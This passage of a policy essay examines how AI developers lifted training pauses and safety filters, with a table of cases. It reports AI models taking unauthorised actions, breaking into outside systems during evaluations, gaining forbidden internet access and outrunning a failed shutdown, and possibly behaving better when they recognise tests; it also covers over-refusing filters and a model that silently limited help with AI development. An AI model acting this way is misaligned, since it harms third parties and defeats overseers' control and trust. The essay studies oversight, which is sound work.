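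But the example assumes that the pause averts half the loss. If rivals would build the same systems a few months later, a pause by one company might avert only 1% of it, and then the public's threshold would be 50% too. The disagreement is therefore largely about how much one company can achieve by stopping. Anthropic thinks it would achieve little by pausing alone and would lose its influence over the others. Its critics think a pause by a leading developer might persuade governments to act. Nobody has tried a pause at that scale, so neither side has much evidence.

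Someone who accepts Anthropic's reasoning can still doubt that the company should judge when it applies. Anthropic sets its own goals, assesses its progress and decides what to remove from its reports, and Williams and Freund complained that it would be "grading its own homework". It must get an outside review only if the trust asks for one, or if a report on a model past the research-automation threshold leaves out so much that readers could not judge the risk themselves. Williams and Freund suggested that Anthropic could commit to minimum staffing or spending on its safety goals, and push harder for the regulation that, by its own argument, is needed.

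Anthropic publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals that it calls ambitious but achievable, and says it will "strive to avoid" making a goal easier merely because the company failed to reach it. It has made no similar promise about its safety policy.

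## How AI restrictions have been lifted, and what a written condition would need

The frameworks contain few rules for relaxing safeguards, but by the end of 2026 restrictions had been lifted in several cases. OpenAI and Anthropic had each paused some of their own work after a model did something it should not have, and later resumed that work. The US government had also forced one model off the market for a few weeks. Most of the pauses affected reinforcement learning (RL), a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores.

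| Restriction | Began | Ended | Condition stated beforehand | Who decided to lift it | Evidence made public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: internal use of a long-running model | Unknown | Several weeks before 20 July, for limited use | None | OpenAI | A replay of past failures, without figures |
| OpenAI: RL training of models for release | Late July or early August | Two weeks later | None | OpenAI | A list of new controls |
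| OpenAI: its largest RL run | By 18 August | 28 August | "More evidence of alignment" | OpenAI | New requirements, and tests of a related model |
| OpenAI: RL training and internal use of frontier models | 20 September | 1 October | Confidence in additional safeguards | OpenAI | A summary of attempts to break out |
| Anthropic: outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models | Late July | By 31 August | None | Anthropic | A list of practices for evaluators |
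| Anthropic: higher-risk RL environments | Summer | Mostly by 31 August | For the rest, a manual review or a better monitor | Anthropic | A description of the new monitoring |
| US government: Claude Fable 5 | 12 June | 30 June | None | US government | Anthropic's account of a new filter and government tests |

### How the restrictions ended

OpenAI built a model that could work on its own for days, but withdrew it after it took unauthorised actions during limited use inside the company. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company decided to bring it back. Staff put the model back into situations where it had misbehaved, and new monitoring caught considerably more of the bad behaviour. They judged everything the monitoring missed to be of low severity. But OpenAI gave no figures, and the judgement is debatable. In one missed case, the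 model issued a command to kill every process it had permission to kill on its machine, and the command failed only because it timed out.

The larger pause followed a July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI shut down a service it used for training on 20 July, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. It then stopped RL training for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. The public learned of this on 18 August, after the two weeks had ended, from OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

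OpenAI kept its largest planned RL run on hold for longer, to "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding", meaning evidence that the model behaves as its developers intend. This was a condition of sorts, but OpenAI did not specify what evidence it needed, how much, or who would judge it. It restarted the run ten days later because, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026), new safety and security requirements were in place. That isn't quite the same condition, since a company can improve its security without learning anything about whether its model is aligned.

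OpenAI did publish some evidence about the behaviour of Astra, its newest model. In tests where a model could cheat by attacking nearby systems, Astra's predecessor, running without its usual safeguards, tried to do so 56% of the time, and Astra never did. But the restarted run was for future versions of Astra, which might behave differently.

On 20 September, 23 days after that restart, OpenAI stopped again because a research model had gained limited internet access that it was not supposed to have. The Associated Press reported that month that OpenAI would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. Teams of AI agents then tried to break out of the research environments and found previously unknown flaws. OpenAI fixed them and resumed on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI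 reported that it had found no way onto the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding what they were doing from its monitoring. This is the closest to a threshold in any of OpenAI's cases, but "trivially" is vague and the statement appeared three weeks after the decision.

Nobody outside OpenAI seems to have confirmed that it was ready. In a separate pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, had found several weaknesses in its internal systems. OpenAI told them it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

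Anthropic stopped external cyber evaluations after finding that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during such tests. By the time it published *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) on 31 August, it had resumed them under new rules, which include checking before every evaluation that the test environment is sealed. It had also restarted most of its paused RL environments, the sets of practice tasks used in training.

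Anthropic had come closer to a written stand-down criterion in the spring. In April it froze all changes to its RL environments for about a month. Reviewers flagged more than a tenth of the environments, and each flagged one could return only after someone had fixed and re-certified it. Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security and related work, and set "strict exit criteria" that each team had to meet before returning to its previous work. These rules tied the end of a restriction to finished work instead of a date. They still depended on the people applying them, and Anthropic found that reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which kept flawed environments in training for too long.

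Claude Fable 5 is the only case in which someone other than the developer decided. Anthropic released the model on 9 June, and three days later the US government ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the order gave no specific details of the government's concern. The company understood the problem to be a method of getting past the model's safeguards, but it had no written condition to meet.

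Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the method in over 99% of cases, and government researchers tested it. The government lifted the controls after 18 days (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*), and customers got the model back the next day. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several weaker models could find the software flaws that caused the alarm. If so, the suspension prevented very little harm, and lifting it should not have depended on a new filter.

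Anthropic and other companies have since begun drafting a severity scale for such bypasses. It would score each bypass on how much it adds to an attacker's abilities, how many tasks it works for, how easy it is to turn into an attack, and how easy it is to find. The scale would help a government decide when to step in, but would be less useful for deciding when to withdraw unless the government also agreed to do so once a repair had brought the score below a set value.

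### Whether developers relax too soon

As with its other safeguards, a developer bears much of the burden of a pause but would suffer only part of the harm from ending it too early. Developers might therefore tend to lift restrictions too soon, the opposite of the suspected tendency to keep terrorism alert levels high for too long.

Suppose another week of testing would cost a developer $20 million and has a 5% chance of finding a flaw that would otherwise cause $1 billion of harm. The week is worth $50 million to the public, so the pause should continue. But if the developer would bear only a tenth of the harm, the week is worth $5 million to the developer, so it ends the pause. The developer would keep testing only if the chance of finding a flaw were above 20%, while the public would want testing to continue if the chance were above 2%.

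Some of the record fits this argument. The pauses with published dates lasted between 11 days and a few weeks, which is very short compared with terrorism alert levels. OpenAI wrote in August that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Neither company published a measurable condition for restarting any of the pauses. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI repeated its general commitment to slow or stop work on systems it cannot sufficiently safeguard, but that commitment is a trigger for restrictions and does not set a condition for lifting them.

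OpenAI also gave outsiders no chance to object, because it disclosed the August restart four days afterward and the October restart 22 days afterward.

The September incident is some evidence that OpenAI restarted too soon, but not proof, because a longer pause would have helped only if it had uncovered the fault. OpenAI had tested its research environments for weaknesses during the summer pause, and the incident still happened. In September, teams of AI agents found several flaws within 11 days. OpenAI probably needed a better test in August, and another month of the old one might have found nothing.

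Other facts count against the argument. No law forced OpenAI to pause its training. It also delayed Astra's release in August, and Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) said this could be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its own models because of cyber risks. When OpenAI restarted, it resumed one workload at a time and prioritized safety research. It kept the largest run on hold longer than most other work, although that run was presumably the most expensive to delay. A company that considered only its own costs would have restarted it sooner.

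The strength of the incentive depends on the kind of harm. When a developer's agents break into another company's systems, the developer has to investigate and repair the damage in public. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the computing power OpenAI used to investigate the Hugging Face incident probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, and OpenAI also lost 11 days of training to the September incident. It therefore has selfish reasons to avoid a repeat. OpenAI would bear a much smaller share of the harm if someone used its model to start an epidemic, so early relaxation is a greater worry for safeguards against biological misuse.

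OpenAI also changed its arrangements when it restarted. It now monitors all RL training and evaluations in which its more capable models use tools, and estimates that this adds about 20% to the computing power those models need. In effect, it replaced a disruptive temporary measure with a less disruptive permanent one. This could be a good exchange, but to judge it, outsiders would need to know how often the monitoring misses something, and OpenAI has not published that.

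### Whether filters refuse too much

Many users of AI models have the opposite complaint, that safeguards stay on and block legitimate work. The best evidence comes from Fable 5. Like Opus 4, it uses classifiers as filters, but they send suspicious requests to a weaker model, which Anthropic calls a fallback.

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company knew this would frustrate people, but that the alternative was to delay the model by weeks or months. On 7 August, 59 days after the launch, Anthropic narrowed the filter, and biology fallbacks fell by about 85% in its tests. If those tests reflect normal use, Anthropic now considers at least 85 of every 100 biology requests stopped by the first filter to be acceptable. Users can now get help with laboratory results and symptoms.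 Questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model, so professional biologists cannot use Fable 5 for much of their work.

This change weakens a safeguard, and Anthropic published a figure only for its benefit. It reported how many fewer requests the new filter blocks, but not how many dangerous ones it lets through. About that risk, it wrote only that it had verified the filter would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use material.

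The cyber filter, by contrast, became stricter. Anthropic got the government to end its suspension by adding a new filter, which flagged more harmless requests during routine coding. Within two months, the same model had one filter tightened and another loosened, so its restrictions did not ratchet in either direction.

Published refusal rates are hard to interpret. Tech Jacks Solutions repeated an early Anthropic figure that Fable 5 fell back to a weaker model in fewer than 5% of sessions, but nobody outside the company had verified it. Such an average can hide much higher rates in particular fields. If 3% of sessions concern biology and the filter stops all of those and no others, the average is 3%, but a biologist is refused every time. OpenAI reported that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in a test of attempts to get forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for its predecessor. It warned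 that the safeguards would sometimes stop legitimate work, but did not say how often.

Fable 5 at first limited its help with developing advanced AI models without telling users. After complaints, Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that it had made "the wrong tradeoff" and would make these safeguards visible, though it did not promise to remove them. Visibility still affects how long a safeguard lasts, because people can't complain about a refusal they don't know about, and complaints are one reason a company might relax a filter.

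The two complaints are compatible because they concern measures that burden different people. A pause is expensive for the developer, and the pauses ended within weeks. A filter mostly burdens the users it turns away, and Anthropic took almost two months to narrow its biology filter, which still blocked dual-use questions afterward. Blame may also help to keep filters tight. If a terrorist used Claude to make a virus, journalists and regulators would blame Anthropic, but few people would trace a delayed medicine to a blocked request.

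### An illustrative condition for a biology filter

Suppose a developer's filter sends every virology question to a weaker model, and the developer wants the stronger model to answer the routine ones. The condition below is an illustration that no developer has adopted, and I chose the numbers to show how the parts fit together.

1. Outside biosecurity experts write 1,600 dangerous requests that the narrower filter should stop, and keep them secret from the engineers who build it. Testers try the first 800 on both the old filter and the new one.
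2. The new filter passes if no more than three of the 800 get through.
3. The old filter then stays in place for 60 days, while outside specialists try to defeat a test copy of the new one. If they find a method that works for a wide range of dangerous requests, the developer repairs the filter and starts again from the first test.
4. After the 60 days, a second team tries the other 800 requests with stronger elicitation, meaning more effort to get dangerous help out of the model. It uses every bypass discovered so far and can try each request 50 times. The limit is still three.
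5. A reviewer whom the developer neither chose nor pays checks the results and any repairs, and publishes a decision within 14 days. If the filter has passed, the developer must start relaxing it or publish its reasons for not doing so.
6. Vetted laboratories get the new filter for 30 days, then a tenth of other users for 30 days, then everyone.
7. If the monitoring team or the reviewer confirms a broad bypass at any stage, the engineer on duty restores the old filter within an hour. Staff rehearse this every month.

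The limit of three puts the burden of proof on the developer. A filter that let through 1% of such requests would have only a 4% chance of passing the first test, but one that let through 0.5% would also fail more often than not. A filter would have to let through only about 0.25% to pass six times in seven. A developer that thought this too strict could pay for a larger set of requests, which would separate good filters from bad ones more reliably.

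The comparison with the old filter shows how much protection is lost. If the old filter let through one request in 800 and the new one lets through three, the relaxation may have tripled the leaks, although counts this small make that estimate very uncertain. The reviewer would have to decide whether making work easier for thousands of virologists justifies the possible increase. No test can settle this, because the answer depends on how much harm each leak could do.

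The monthly rehearsal is there because a restore rule can fail even when everyone agrees with it. In August OpenAI told its staff to pause any activity that triggered the most serious kind of alert unless they could show within 30 minutes that the alert was false. When the research model gained internet access in September, monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for another two and a half hours, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026).

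Restoring a filter can't take back answers the model has already given, which is why the first stage is limited to vetted laboratories. The procedure would be useless for a model whose weights are public, because anyone with a copy could remove the filter.

### If models behave differently under test

A model's beliefs about its situation can evidently change its behaviour, so a model that recognises a test might behave better than it would in real use. After its models attacked real systems, Anthropic admitted that its pre-release checks had given no warning of misalignment that severe. Its preliminary investigation suggested that the models had been told their surroundings were simulated and might have explained away signs that they were not.

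This objection is more serious for the pauses than for the biology filter. OpenAI's evidence on Astra concerns the model's own choices, so it would mean little if Astra had noticed that the chance to cheat was a trap. The illustrative condition mainly tests a separate filter, and there is no obvious reason to expect that filter to hide its mistakes. The test would still be misleading if the stronger model deliberately gave poor answers to dangerous requests and the testers counted these as harmless. They should therefore count any dangerous request that gets past the filter as a miss, however useless the answer.

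People also behave differently under test. Experts who write 1,600 dangerous requests may not think of what a real attacker would ask, or how they might split a dangerous question into 20 innocent ones. The staged release helps because reviewers can compare real conversations with the test requests and write new test requests where the two differ. But real attackers are rare and might not turn up in the first 60 days. I think this is the weakest part of the condition, and a long hold period wouldn't fix it.

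### If new models arrive before the hold period ends

The illustrative condition takes at least 134 days from first test to full release, and AI companies replace their models quickly. When Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July, blocked requests went to Claude Opus 4.8. By 7 August, blocked biology requests went to the newer Opus 5. Part of what a reviewer would have to compare had changed in less than six weeks.

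If each new model restarted the hold period, the developer might never relax the filter, even though nobody had decided to keep it. If the developer applied the old results to every new model, it would relax safeguards on untested models. A compromise is to attach the hold period to the filter. Days already served would then count for a new model, but the second team would have to repeat its 800 requests on that model before the developer relaxed the filter for it.

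The limit should also become stricter as models improve, because each leak could do more harm. If a leak from the new model would be twice as dangerous, the acceptable rate falls from 1% to 0.5%. To show that the model meets the lower limit with the same confidence, still allowing three misses, testers would need about 1,600 requests instead of 800. Writing the extra requests takes money and scarce experts, but not necessarily more time, since several teams can work at once.

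The hold period could be shorter for the same reason. It gives people time to find bypasses, and 60 specialists might find more in ten days than ten specialists would in 60 days. Some delay would still be useful, because attackers pick up new methods from each other and build on them.

Such a rule is harder to apply to a training pause, because the finished model does not exist yet. OpenAI could test the environment and the monitoring before it restarted its largest run, but it could only guess how the finished model would behave. A condition for restarting would have to split the run into stages and require the model to pass a new test after each stage before training continued.
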